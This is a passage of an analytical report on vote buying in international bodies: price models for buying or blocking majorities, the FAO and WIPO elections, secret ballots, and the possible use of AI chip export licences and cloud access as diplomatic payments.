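A blocker that bids first always spends least by paying all *n* members. The total cost is *nW*/*q*, where *W* is the amount the rival would spend and *q* is the number of votes the rival needs. In a 35-member body, if the rival would spend $100 million, the blocker must spend about $194 million when *q* = 18 and $146 million when *q* = 24.

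A blocker that can't afford an offer large enough to deter its rival should offer nothing, since the rival would outbid it. Le Breton, Sudhölter and Zaporozhets (2012) describe the same logic in *Sequential legislative lobbying*, where the first buyer makes an offer only if it will deter any credible reply. The rival then keeps its money, so payments from only one side are not evidence that the other side had none.

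### Members who are not indifferent

Most governments would rather vote one way than the other. If each member of the body would need *c* to vote no even without a rival, the blocker's total becomes

*mW*/(*m* − (*n* − *q*)) + *mc*.

Each extra member now costs something, so paying everyone may not be cheapest. With *q* = 18, *W* at $100 million and *c* at $10 million, the blocker spends least by paying 30 members, at about $531 million. Paying all 35 would cost about $544 million, and paying only 18 would cost $1.98 billion.

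A coalition just large enough to block is seldom the cheapest. Buying 18 members costs 18(*W* + *c*) and buying 19 costs 19(*W*/2 + *c*), so 18 is cheaper only if *c* is more than 8.5 times *W*. In this example, each government would have to value its own vote at more than $850 million.

Groseclose and Snyder did not get this condition quite right. They had treated the body as if it had a continuous range of voters instead of a countable number, and Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, showed that the condition they gave for bare majorities was incorrect. The idea that buyers often do best to buy extra votes survived. Dippel (2012), in *Groseclose and Snyder in finite legislatures*, found that the model's main results hold in small bodies, and that Banks's treatment had not been fully general either. (This is the same Dippel who studied the whaling votes.)

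A buyer trying to block a finding may have to pay even the members that already oppose it. A lone buyer gets their votes for free, but a rival can try to buy them. *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab* (Fehrler and Schneider, 2019) gives an example with seven members, where four votes decide. Three already lean the first buyer's way by 12.5 points each, and the other four lean against it by 19.5 each. If the rival will spend only 12, it can't win over any of the three supporters, so the first buyer only has to pay one opponent 32. If the rival will spend 60, unpaid supporters would be easy to buy, so the cheapest safe plan pays about 40 to each of three opponents and 7 or 8 to each of the three supporters, for 142 in all.

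Members that nobody can buy change the price too. Suppose *s* members will vote for the finding and *f* against it whatever anyone offers. The blocker can pay the other *n* − *s* − *f*, and the rival then has to win back *q* − *s* of them. The cost of paying them all is

(*n* − *s* − *f*)*W*/(*q* − *s*).

If the 17 sponsors and three opponents from the September 2026 vote on Iran are treated as firm, 15 members remain. With a fixed threshold of 18, the rival would need only one of them, so the blocker would have to spend 15*W*. With a threshold of 24, the rival would need seven and the blocker would spend about 2.1*W*. With no firm members, the prices were 1.94*W* and 1.46*W*. Committed supporters greatly raise the price of blocking when they are almost numerous enough to adopt the finding alone.

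### Who makes the last offer

All the prices in the contest between two buyers have assumed that the rival bids last. If the supporter of the finding has to bid first, it is the one that has to leave no cheap way to break its coalition. Let the blocker be willing to spend *B*, and suppose again that members are indifferent. The blocker needs *n* − *q* + 1 noes, so the supporter's cheapest safe plan is to pay everyone, at a cost of

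*nB*/(*n* − *q* + 1).

With 35 members, that is 1.94*B* if *q* is 18 and 2.92*B* if *q* is 24. A supporter unwilling to spend that much makes no offer, and the blocker then wins by spending almost nothing. The next table shows how much the blocker must be willing to spend, as a share of the supporter's limit *W*.

| Adoption threshold | Blocker bids first | Blocker bids last |
|---|---|---|
| *q* = 18 | 1.94*W* | 0.51*W* |
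| *q* = 24 | 1.46*W* | 0.34*W* |

A blocker that bids first also has to spend the whole sum to win. A blocker that bids last usually has to spend only enough to overcome any reluctance to vote no. That amount is the flat price with *c* in place of *v*.

Groseclose and Snyder argued that a defender of the status quo often bids last, because a proposal has to beat the status quo to pass. A government blocking a finding would seem to have this advantage, but they also pointed out that a coalition may have to hold together over several sessions, which gives its opponents more chances to break it. The governments that postponed the IMO's shipping fee in October 2025 faced the question again a year later, and sponsors of a failed threshold finding could come back with newer test results. A government that needs only a few months' delay may be able to bid last by waiting until just before the vote.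 To stop the finding for good, it has to make its coalition too expensive to break at every later meeting.

Often there is no natural reason for either side to bid last. Fehrler and Schneider cite an objection by the economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, who saw no reason why both sides couldn't approach the members at the same time. When offers are simultaneous, each buyer has to guess what the other will offer, and usually does best to vary its own offers unpredictably. In a three-member example, the side seeking a change pays 5 in total to be certain of winning when it bids first. With simultaneous offers, it offers 2.25 on average and still wins at least 96 percent of the time.

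In *Vote Buying: General Elections* (2008) and *Vote Buying: Legislatures and Lobbying* (2009), Eddie Dekel, Matthew Jackson and Asher Wolinsky replaced the fixed last move with bidding in which buyers can keep answering each other's offers, so being second is no longer an advantage in itself. The stronger side can win cheaply if members are indifferent to the outcome, a simple majority decides, and each side knows what the other would spend. The weaker side can then see that it would lose a bidding war, so it has little reason to start one. A first bidder no longer has to spend almost twice its rival's limit, because it can wait to see whether the rival bids at all.

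### Students as vote buyers

Fehrler and Schneider tested the Groseclose and Snyder model with 162 students in Zurich. Each student played one of the two buyers for real money, while a computer cast the members' votes and always took the better deal. The table shows four of the settings with seven members, in which the first buyer wanted a change and the second buyer bid after seeing the first buyer's offers. The model predicts that the first buyer will win every time.

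| Worth of winning to the second buyer | Members' reluctance | Members paid, predicted and actual | Total offered, predicted and actual | First buyer won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.5 | 7 and 5.6 | 25 and 69 | 80% |
| 12 | 19.5 | 4 and 4.9 | 128 and 149 | 73% |
| 60 | 0.5 | 7 and 6.3 | 109 and 126 | 66% |
| 60 | 19.5 | 6 and 3.8 | 238 and 141 | 49% |

The students bought more votes than they needed, and fewer when members were more reluctant. They were much less accurate in how much they offered. They offered almost three times what was necessary in the cheapest setting, but in the most expensive one about a third offered nothing, although a winning offer would have been profitable.

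Some second buyers also paid more than winning was worth to them, which explained 36 percent of their wins that contradicted the prediction. Governments may do the same for prestige, which would make *W* an unreliable ceiling on what a rival will spend.

When both sides bid at once, the buyer seeking a change won more often, contrary to the prediction, and its success rate in the third setting rose from 66 to 90 percent. The experiment supports the idea of buying spare votes better than it supports any exact price. It doesn't show how governments respond to offers, because the members were software with fixed instructions.

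### How well governments fit the models

Dal Bó's near-zero price is better read as a lower limit than as a forecast, because it requires payments that depend on how other governments vote, and none of the documented cases involves one. Japan's alleged threat to Dominica concerned Dominica's own vote, as did the American warnings to India before the IAEA Board's votes on Iran. A donor might informally show special gratitude to whichever country tipped the balance, but an ambassador would find it awkward to explain an offer of $10 million that falls to $1 if enough other countries accept.

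Low prices in the real world don't show that anyone uses such a scheme. Dal Bó suggests that the scheme could help explain why interest groups seem to get political favours so cheaply, and cites American figures in which the benefits were around 10,000 times the spending. The extra US aid for rotating members of the Security Council was also small. Both have simpler explanations. A vote that is hardly ever decisive is worth little to the buyer, and a government with no interest in the subject asks little for its vote, so the flat price is already low when θ is close to zero.

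Governments do care about their recorded votes. Before the Iraq war, the press stories about inducements that worried Baroness Amos raised *c*. A buyer gets the discount that Louis-Sidois and Musolff found only if members know about each other's offers, but members will usually want more money if the public knows too.

Governments can make threats in public more easily than they can offer bribes. Before the shipping vote in October 2025, American cabinet members listed penalties for any country that supported the fee, so every government knew that the others faced them too. That may have persuaded some that the fee would fail whatever they did. But the vote to postpone was close, and few governments could have been sure that their votes wouldn't matter.

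A buyer who is unsure how other governments will vote has another reason to pay for spare votes. The sponsors of the 2003 Iraq resolution had no reliable count of their support. But they needed five of the six undecided members, so they could buy only one spare vote.

The Groseclose and Snyder model gives a rough idea of how much this favoured France. If the sponsors had paid all six members first, France would have had to win back two, so the sponsors would have had to spend three times the most France was willing to spend. If France had paid all six first, the sponsors would have had to win back five, so France would have had to spend only 1.2 times the sponsors' maximum. But the United States could easily have outspent France. The calculation also treats the six as indifferent, when most doubted the case for war or faced voters who opposed it.

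No court will enforce a promise to pay for a vote, so a government that sells its vote has to trust the buyer. India waited years for the benefits of its nuclear deal. Dal Bó assumes that a buyer keeps its promises to protect its reputation, and Louis-Sidois and Musolff suggest that repeated dealings could have the same effect. These incentives work well enough for ordinary aid, which other governments can see arriving, but badly for a promise to pay large sums for decisive votes, because if the scheme succeeds, nobody ever sees the buyer pay such a sum.

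The seller can cheat as well. In Groseclose and Snyder's model, members vote for whoever makes the better offer, but a real government can encourage both sides and decide later, as the three African presidents may have done in 2003. A buyer can protect itself by paying after the vote or in instalments, but the seller then has to trust the buyer for longer and may demand more.

Repeated dealings help the members too. In Dal Bó's model, talk alone can't stop them from selling, but they may be able to resist if they will meet again and can punish whoever sells. Chile and Mexico managed something like this over Iraq in 2003. A regional group could go further by refusing to support the seller's next candidacy for a seat. That would add to *c*, and a buyer would have to cover the increase for every vote it bought from the group.

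## Secret ballots and debt relief in elections of UN agency heads

UN agencies generally elect their heads by secret ballot. This should discourage vote buying, because the government paying for a vote can't check how the delegate voted, and a delegate can promise a yes, vote no and still ask for the money. Allegations of inducements have continued nonetheless. Some of the most detailed concern the June 2019 election for director-general of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO).

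### The 2019 election at the FAO

Five governments had nominated candidates by the 28 February deadline, FAO (2019) announced: Médi Moungui of Cameroon, Qu Dongyu of China, Catherine Geslain-Lanéelle of France, Davit Kirvalidze of Georgia and Ramesh Chand of India. Cameroon withdrew Moungui in March, and India withdrew Chand ten days before the vote. An unnamed FAO source thought India's prime minister had made the decision to withdraw Chand.

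The United States wanted Qu to lose. *Outfoxed and Outgunned* (Lynch and Gramer, 2019) reports that Kevin Moley, the State Department official responsible for international organisations, told American diplomats in January to do everything they could to thwart Beijing's ambitions. The United States later told FAO members in a paper that "our primary objective is to beat the Chinese candidate". *Chinese candidate takes FAO top job amid US concerns* (Chadwick, 2019) reports that the paper asked members to back whichever of Qu's rivals was better placed in each round and mentioned "instances of pressure" in the campaign.

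Qu won in the first round on 23 June with 108 of the 191 votes, against 71 for Geslain-Lanéelle and 12 for Kirvalidze. Qu needed 96 to win outright, so 13 fewer votes would have forced a second round. The other two candidates' combined 83 votes were well short of a majority, so splitting the opposition vote didn't cost Qu's opponents the election.

The table lists the main claims about the Chinese campaign.

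| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| China waived $78.4 million of Cameroon's debt | Documented: China's foreign ministry confirmed it |
| China cancelled more than $5 billion of that debt | False |
| Cameroon withdrew its candidate | Documented |
| Debt relief was the price of the withdrawal | Commentators' claim |
| China threatened to stop buying Brazilian and Uruguayan farm goods | Press reports, repeated second-hand |
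| Some members' arrears or debts vanished before the vote | Unnamed diplomat: the FAO and China's delegation neither denied it nor commented |
| China pressed governments to prove how they had voted | Unnamed diplomats |
| A delegate showed a ballot paper to the hall | Documented |

### Did debt relief buy Cameroon's withdrawal?

On 18 January 2019 Yang Jiechi, a senior Chinese diplomat, met Cameroon's president, Paul Biya. China's foreign ministry later told CNN (2019) that China had agreed to waive the interest-free government loans that Cameroon had not repaid by the end of 2018. Neither government announced the waiver at the time. It became public only after a Chinese news report mistakenly put the sum at $5.2 billion, roughly the total Cameroon had borrowed from China since 2000. StopBlaBlaCam, a Cameroonian fact-checking site, corrected that figure.

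Cameroon's letter withdrawing Moungui reached the FAO on 21 March. EPGE (2019), a French group that studies economic warfare, wrote that the withdrawal followed a Chinese promise to cancel part of Cameroon's debt. Africanews (2019) wrote that Moungui had withdrawn "ostensibly at the behest of China" and mentioned the write-off in the next sentence.

The dates don't fit this story very well, because Cameroon still had a candidate when nominations closed, almost six weeks after the meeting with Yang. China could have paid in advance. *China, Cameroon vow to jointly build Belt and Road*, a report by the Chinese state media outlet CGTN, says that Biya promised Yang closer cooperation in multilateral affairs, but that is a standard phrase in accounts of such meetings. If EPGE means a later promise, the January waiver isn't evidence of it.

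Cameroon would also probably have got the waiver anyway. At a summit with African leaders in September 2018, Xi Jinping had promised to cancel interest-free loans due by the end of that year for Africa's poorest and most indebted countries, and Cameroon's waiver matches those terms. China had already forgiven Cameroon between $30 million and $34 million in each of 2001, 2007 and 2010. CNN offers reasons other than vote buying for the suspicious-looking silence about the 2019 waiver, namely that aid to Africa was unpopular in China and that other debtors might have asked for the same treatment.

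Candidates also withdraw for reasons unrelated to money. In 2025 Mexico's candidate to lead UNESCO, Gabriela Ramos, unexpectedly withdrew. Massala (2025) alleges no payment and describes the Egyptian and Congolese camps seeking votes from Latin America, which no longer had its own candidate.

Still, if a buyer did want to spend money on a secret election, it would make sense to buy a withdrawal, because the government has to announce it in writing and the buyer can verify it. Moungui's withdrawal from the FAO election also left Africa without a candidate. If he had stayed in and taken 13 votes from Qu, there would have been a second round, although many of those votes might then have gone back to Qu.

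### Trade threats and unpaid dues

The evidence for trade threats is thin. *Using Bribery and Threats, China Seizes Another UN Agency*, an article in the right-wing American magazine The New American, repeats reports that Beijing threatened several countries, including Brazil and Uruguay, with a ban on their agricultural exports to China. Both publicly supported Qu, as did Argentina, according to Agência Brasil (2019). MercoPress reported that Uruguay's foreign minister announced the country's support while meeting China's deputy prime minister in Montevideo. Countries that sell a lot of food to China could have wanted to please it without being threatened.

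A buyer can check whether a government publicly endorses a candidate, but the government can still vote for somebody else. Italy instead told both France and China beforehand that it would vote for the French candidate, according to government sources in ANSA's *Italy voted for French candidate* (2019). China had no way to verify how Italy voted either.

The rumour about arrears came from a European diplomat quoted by AFP, and the French news site Inf'OGM repeated it. Ten members had indeed lost their votes because they owed more than two years' dues. According to the FAO's conference report, the conference restored all ten votes at the members' request, and Chad then paid enough that it would have regained its vote anyway. The report does not give the source of Chad's money.

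The debts could be small. Liberia owed about $15,000 in total, and the conference let it pay over four years. A rich government could cheaply gain a friendly voter by clearing such a debt. But no government needed to do so in 2019, since members in arrears could get their votes back without paying first.

### Asking for proof

A buyer can also try to defeat ballot secrecy. The Diplomat's *Trouble at the UN* (2022) cites diplomatic sources who said China had pressed developing countries for evidence of how they had voted. Western governments had worried about phones and cameras before the election.

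Immediately before the vote, the outgoing director-general, José Graziano da Silva, banned cameras, mobile phones and smartwatches from the voting area, according to FAO's *Procedimientos de votación de conformidad con el párrafo 10 del artículo XII* (2019). Delegates had to leave them in a basket at the entrance. If the tellers enforced this properly, few delegates could have taken a photograph, even if someone had asked them to. One delegate got round the ban by holding up a ballot paper in front of the whole hall. The conference noted that this violated the secrecy of the vote but let the result stand.

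Western states then asked for stricter rules. China and its supporters objected that states had a sovereign right to photograph their ballot papers. Allowing photographs would suit anyone buying votes, but a better argument for it is that the vote belongs to the government, and secrecy prevents the government from checking that its delegate followed instructions. Secrecy can therefore make it easier to bribe the delegate personally.

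The compromise, FAO's *Draft Voluntary Code of Conduct for Voting procedures under Rule XII* (2023), was weak. It asks delegates not to display completed ballots and says that they "should best leave" recording devices outside the voting area, whereas in 2019 they were required to leave them outside. The draft isn't legally binding, and it covers only the election of the director-general.

### Washington's campaign at WIPO

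The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) administers international treaties on patents and trademarks. In March 2020, Daren Tang of Singapore beat Wang Binying, a longtime WIPO official from China, in a secret ballot for the agency's top post. The vote was 55 to 28, according to *China and the UN System* (Godement, 2020). *A rare defeat* (2020), a column in The Manila Times, says that the United States had lobbied hard for Tang and made clear that it did not want a Chinese head of the agency.

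Lobbying isn't a side payment, and governments could have had their own reasons to prefer Tang. China's share of the vote fell from 57 percent at the FAO to 34 percent at WIPO in little more than eight months. That drop would be odd if Chinese money could reliably win secret ballots, unless American offers or threats had outweighed it. But the two electorates were very different. Nearly every member of the FAO voted in 2019, while a committee of 83 chose WIPO's nominee. Patents also matter most to countries that own many of them.

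Because both ballots were secret, nobody can check directly whether the countries that switched sides had received something from Washington or Beijing.

### Two buyers and one

In *On the buyability of voting bodies*, Morgan and Várdy (2011) assume that buyers in a secret ballot can see the result but not individual votes, so they can only promise to pay if the result goes their way. They find that secrecy is effective against vote buying when buyers compete, but much less so when there is only one buyer.

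For example, suppose 18 no votes are enough to block a finding in the 35-member body used in the earlier price calculations. All 35 members think the finding is accurate, and each would need to be paid $10 million to vote against its own judgment, even in secret.

A lone blocker can promise 18 members slightly more than $10 million each if the finding fails. As long as all 18 vote no, each vote is decisive, so a member that votes yes instead lets the finding pass and loses the payment. This gives members a reason to keep their promises even though nobody can see how they vote. Blocking costs about $180 million, the same as in an open vote.

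Secrecy makes the lone buyer's job a bit harder, because a member that doubts the other 17 has no reason to vote no. But if part of the $10 million was compensation for criticism at home, secrecy also saves the buyer that part.

If a rival bids last and will spend up to $100 million to get the finding adopted, the blocker's cheapest defence in an open vote is to buy more votes than it needs, paying 30 members about $531 million in total. This defence fails in a secret ballot. If 30 members were going to vote no, none of them would be decisive, so each could vote honestly and still collect the money when the finding failed.

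That leaves the blocker with a bare coalition of 18, which the rival can break by winning over any one member. Such a coalition costs $1.98 billion against this rival, so secrecy almost quadruples the price. The increase would be smaller if the paid members could agree that some would step in whenever others defected, but with secret ballots they would have to trust one another to vote as agreed.

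Morgan and Várdy also find that a larger body is harder for a lone buyer to buy, because the buyer needs more votes. But when buyers compete, a larger body can be easier to buy, because it can be harder to defend. Suppose the finding's supporter has to bid first, votes are open and members are indifferent. The supporter must then bid enough that a blocker cannot buy any majority for *B*.

| Members | What the supporter must spend |
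|---|---|
| 1 | *B* |
| 3 | 1.5*B* |
| 35 | 1.94*B* |
| 191 | 1.99*B* |

A supporter that could spend 1.7*B* would protect a committee of three but give up on a body of 35. Beyond 35 members, size makes almost no difference. If members are reluctant to vote no, the blocker must also spend more to sway a larger body, so adding members may make blocking easier or harder.

According to *On the Buyability of Voting Bodies*, payments are most dangerous when they can depend on both a member's own vote and each side's share of the votes. Dal Bó's scheme, which promises members large payments if their votes are decisive, depends on both. A secret ballot prevents it even if the body publishes the totals, because the buyer can't tell which members voted as it asked.

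*Unlocking Democratic Efficiency* (2023) models a committee whose members promise one another payments that depend only on what the committee decides. Governments that wanted an accurate finding could use such promises to compensate members that would lose from it. But the model assumes that members can enforce the promises, which governments usually can't.

### Paying members to stay away

A secret ballot hides how a member votes but not whether it votes. *Negative Vote Buying and the Secret Ballot* (Morgan and Vardy, 2012) finds that, under secrecy, a buyer does best by paying lukewarm supporters to turn up and lukewarm opponents to stay away. Under an open ballot, the buyer could still pay opponents to stay away, but this would never be the best use of its money. Secrecy can therefore increase vote buying, in the sense that more people act against their own preferences, and it may reduce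 the cost of winning.

Similarly, after New York adopted the secret ballot in the late nineteenth century, parties bought far fewer votes directly but started paying their opponents' likely supporters not to vote, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Vote Buying*.

Neither agency election seems to have involved paying members to stay away. The FAO had 192 accredited members in 2019, and 191 of them cast valid votes. At WIPO, all 83 committee members voted. Paying a friendly government's arrears would instead be a way of paying a supporter to turn up.

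Buying absences would be more tempting in a body that rules on findings. A government with no strong view can easily find a reason for its ambassador to be elsewhere, and if the body needs a fixed number of yes votes, a supporter's absence hurts a finding as much as a no vote. Basing the threshold on total membership rather than votes cast therefore protects against some purchases, but not against paying supporters to stay away.

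### Other ways round the secrecy

A buyer can make its offer to a whole region or bloc. *G77 & China Plenary members reached a consensus to support Dr Qu* (Lin, 2019) reports that the Group of 77 and China, a coalition of developing countries, endorsed Qu six days before the FAO election, when he was its only remaining candidate. This public commitment was not binding. The coalition has more than 130 members and Qu received only 108 votes, so if nearly all members voted, at least 20 or so must have voted for somebody else. The secret ballot seems to have let them go against the endorsement, whether or not anybody had paid for it.

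Some benefits depend only on who wins, so no one needs to check how each country voted. Africanews noted that China had promised billions for African agriculture, and argued that this support would arrive faster and with multilateral backing if Qu led the FAO. A country that expected to benefit had a reason to vote for Qu, but would benefit from his win even if it had voted for the French candidate. Any candidate backed by a rich government can make this kind of campaign promise, which is hard to distinguish from a side payment.

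Secrecy also works less well in small groups. If a buyer pays all five undecided members of a committee and gets three extra votes, it knows that two of them cheated, though not which two. If it gets none, it knows that all five did. As more governments declare their positions, the buyer has fewer votes to guess about. On the IAEA Board in September 2026, perhaps only 15 members had not openly supported or opposed the report on Iran. A buyer might withhold money from a whole group that delivers too few votes, which gives the group's members a reason to watch one another.

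The buyer may not need to know how a government actually voted. Ascencio and Chang (2024) argue in *Does vote buying undermine confidence in ballot secrecy?* that merely offering to buy a vote can make the voter doubt that the ballot is secret. They studied ordinary elections, but governments have better reasons for doubt than most voters do. American intelligence spied on Security Council delegations before the Iraq war to learn how they meant to vote. If a government believed that China could find out its vote at the FAO, a request for proof might have worked even though the government had no proof to show.

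### What secrecy hides from citizens

The best argument for secret voting is that it protects governments from threats. A government that makes threats but can't tell who defied it has to punish everybody or nobody. The American warnings over the Cuba embargo would have been much less frightening in a secret ballot. Poorer states that depend on one powerful partner would gain the most from secrecy.

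But a secret ballot also prevents a government's own voters from knowing how it voted. This spares the government the embarrassment of being seen to vote no, whether it sold its vote or was afraid to vote honestly. Its parliament can ask how it voted but cannot verify the answer.

Some politicians want more openness in these elections. The UK Foreign Affairs Committee's *In the room* (2021) urged the British government to vote publicly against attempts by states that abuse the system to win leadership posts for their nationals. In a secret ballot, the most the government can do is announce its choice. The South China Morning Post's *China attempting to ‘seize control’ of multilateral organisations to ‘weaponise’ them* reported that the committee also accused China of "bullying" other states into backing its candidates, partly through financial leverage. The committee therefore wanted public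 votes to expose the kind of pressure that secret ballots are supposed to make useless. Supporters of public and secret voting could both be right, since voting openly is often too risky for a debtor but not for a rich country.

Secrecy would also remove most of the evidence of vote buying. Dippel could link Japanese aid to whaling votes only because the whaling commission recorded which countries voted with Japan. If votes were secret, the payments might continue, but researchers would see only that aid went to friendly countries.

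Secret ballots on contested findings would also make it impossible to check whether governments' stated reasons matched their votes. Governments could still give reasons for their votes, as some that abstained on Syria did at the IAEA Board, but nobody could verify them against the ballots. This matters more for a ruling, whose value depends on governments having judged the evidence honestly, than for the election of a director-general, where outsiders mainly need to know who won.

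The IAEA Board's closed-door show of hands hides votes from citizens but not from a buyer with a seat.

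## AI chips, computing power and data centres as payment

A country that leads in AI could buy votes with goods that few others can supply. The most capable AI systems run on specialised chips, many of them designed by the American company Nvidia, and governments control which foreigners may buy these chips. The leading country could also offer cloud access, which lets users run distant chips over the internet, or offer to invest in a data centre, which houses the chips and supplies them with power.

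A buyer of votes wants a payment that the recipient values and that costs the buyer little. The buyer also wants a payment that both sides can explain as something other than payment for a vote, and that the buyer can withdraw if the recipient later votes the wrong way. The ratings below are rough judgements based on the earlier cases and current export rules.

| Payment | Valued by recipient | Cheap to giver | Deniable | Can be withdrawn |
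|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash aid | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Debt relief | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Trade access | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Chip export licences | Medium | High | High | High |
| Cloud access | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Data centre investment | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

Chip licences work well as payment because they only give the recipient permission to buy. The recipient pays for the chips, so the giving government spends nothing and a company in its country makes a sale. The giver risks the chips reaching a rival. A licence is worthless to a country that can't afford the chips or the electricity to run them. Cloud access suits that country better because a ministry or university can use a small amount, although somebody has to pay the provider.

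A government can plausibly deny that an export licence was payment for a vote, because officials already grant and refuse licences on security grounds that outsiders can't check. US law also keeps licence applications confidential, whereas aid budgets and tariff cuts are public. A government can't easily recover chips it has let a country import, but it can refuse the next shipment, and a data centre needs new chips every few years to stay competitive.

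### Chips for the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is the clearest case of chips as a diplomatic reward. In May 2025 it signed an AI agreement with the United States that was expected to give it more advanced chips, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. The Trump administration had just scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system that sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips. But older rules still required approval for each sale, and the chips did not arrive at first, as Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* recounts.

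Later that year Washington approved billions of dollars' worth of AI chip exports to the UAE for a site where OpenAI was to run a data centre. Middle East Eye's *US approves AI chip exports to UAE* adds that a similar agreement with Saudi Arabia was close. According to Digital Watch's *US greenlights Nvidia chip exports to UAE under new AI pact*, the UAE promised to invest in the United States in return, and the first licences excluded G42, the main Emirati AI company. The deal would allow up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, according to GetAssist's *US Greenlights Billions in Nvidia Chip Sales to UAE Under AI Deal*, but GetAssist is a weak source for so large a figure.

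On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, went much further by letting the UAE government and approved companies, now including G42, buy advanced chips without a licence. According to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026), no other Middle Eastern state has this status, not even Israel. Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026) quotes the official notice, in which BIS said that the UAE "played a key role advancing U.S. interests" in the war with Iran that began in February. BIS also cited trade and investment. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) lists Emirati commitments to protect American technology as a further reason.

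Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* (2026) presents the chips in its headline as a reward for the Emirates' support. The case is good evidence that Washington rewards foreign policy support with chips, but weaker evidence that the chips bought the support. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *美国“论功行赏* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, the Emirates first urged Washington not to attack Iran and changed position after Iranian drones hit them. The attacks gave them a reason to support the war apart from the chips.

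The same report shows that one chip decision can have many explanations. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, controls G42. One of his funds invested $500 million in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company four days before Trump's second inauguration. Democrats in Congress suspected a payment for access, while the White House denied any conflict of interest. Outsiders can't tell how much the war, the promised investment or the cryptocurrency deal contributed to the decision. A vote would be another possible reason, and much harder to notice.

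No public record shows a government trading chips or computing access for a vote in an international body. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because the United States has restricted AI chips on a large scale only since October 2022, and the cable about India's IAEA vote took years to leak. But no international body has yet voted on a measure that would stop AI development, so the leading AI states have had less reason to make such an offer.

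### American and Chinese export rules

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for selling foreign countries complete packages of American AI, including chips, models and software. Groups of companies propose the packages and name the countries they want to serve, and the government can help with loans and guarantees. Officials decide which proposals to support, so a friendly vote could help a country get a package, but only if companies want to sell to it.

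*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November, gives Washington more direct control. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centres. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will supply significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS judges applications case by case.

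Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a US measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. This equals the performance of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, released in 2022. Data centres already providing this much computing power must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after its chips arrive.

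Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, whoever the customer is, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers these countries likely to let chips reach China. Sales to companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter reports them. An American firm can therefore fill a data centre in Brazil without the licence that a Brazilian firm would need.

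The BIS rule is meant to keep chips from China, but several of its features would make it useful to a buyer of votes. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so the politicians closest to foreign policy are also involved. If a country on the list voted against Washington and then lost a licence, officials could blame smuggling, perhaps correctly.

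On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), proposed its own controls, which would restrict or ban exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. It invited comments until 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register each transfer, giving the recipient, destination, purpose and expected value.

The draft restricts a large model's core technology if training took at least 10²⁶ operations, if the model has at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), or if it ranks among the world's ten best. 荣 (2026) reports these thresholds in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* and notes that several Chinese models exceed them. Technology that companies have already published openly is exempt.

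The ministry explained the terms in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), an interview carried by China's state broadcaster, 央视新闻. Installing a restricted model abroad would count as an export, but giving foreigners access to it through a website, an app or a programming interface would not. Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centres abroad would get automatic licences for the technology. A country can therefore easily use Chinese AI, but may need Beijing's permission to own the technology or run it on its own machines.

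In the interview, the ministry also promised members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) "more convenience and support" (in translation) for certain technology exports to one another. China launched WAICO in July 2026, and Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan among the founders. Eight more states soon joined, although WAICO had not settled how it would be governed, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) reports that China also offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses.

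The extra support resembles Japan's recruitment of countries to the whaling commission more than a payment for a vote. The ministry has not said what the support will consist of. It announced the benefit three months after the founders signed, so the benefit can explain their decisions only if they expected something like it. But if WAICO ever votes on contested findings, China will already have a reason to give WAICO members preferential treatment.

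Brazil and Indonesia are founders of WAICO, according to Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026), and are among the five countries that the American rule singled out four months later. Nothing shows that their membership led to their treatment under the rule. But because they belong to both groups, China and the United States can now each offer them easier access to AI technology, and each could present the offer as routine licensing.

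### How a leading AI state could build a block

Since no body can yet make a threshold finding, the rest is inference. Suppose the 35-member body from the earlier price calculations has to vote on such a finding. Blocking it would take 18 members, or 12 if adoption requires 24 yes votes. A leading AI state that wants to keep developing AI would first count the members that already doubt the evidence or dislike the halt. It would then look for governments that have a pressing need and no strong opinion on the finding. The countries in the table are only illustrations.

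| Kind of member | What it lacks | What the buyer could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Rich energy exporter, such as Saudi Arabia | Free access to the best chips | Licence-free status like the UAE's |
| Host of foreign data centres, such as Malaysia | A predictable supply of chips | Licences for new sites and existing customers |
| Low-income state, such as Togo | Money, electricity and engineers | Cloud access, training, ordinary aid |
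| Chipmaking ally, such as South Korea | Secure permission for its companies' foreign factories | Longer or broader licences |

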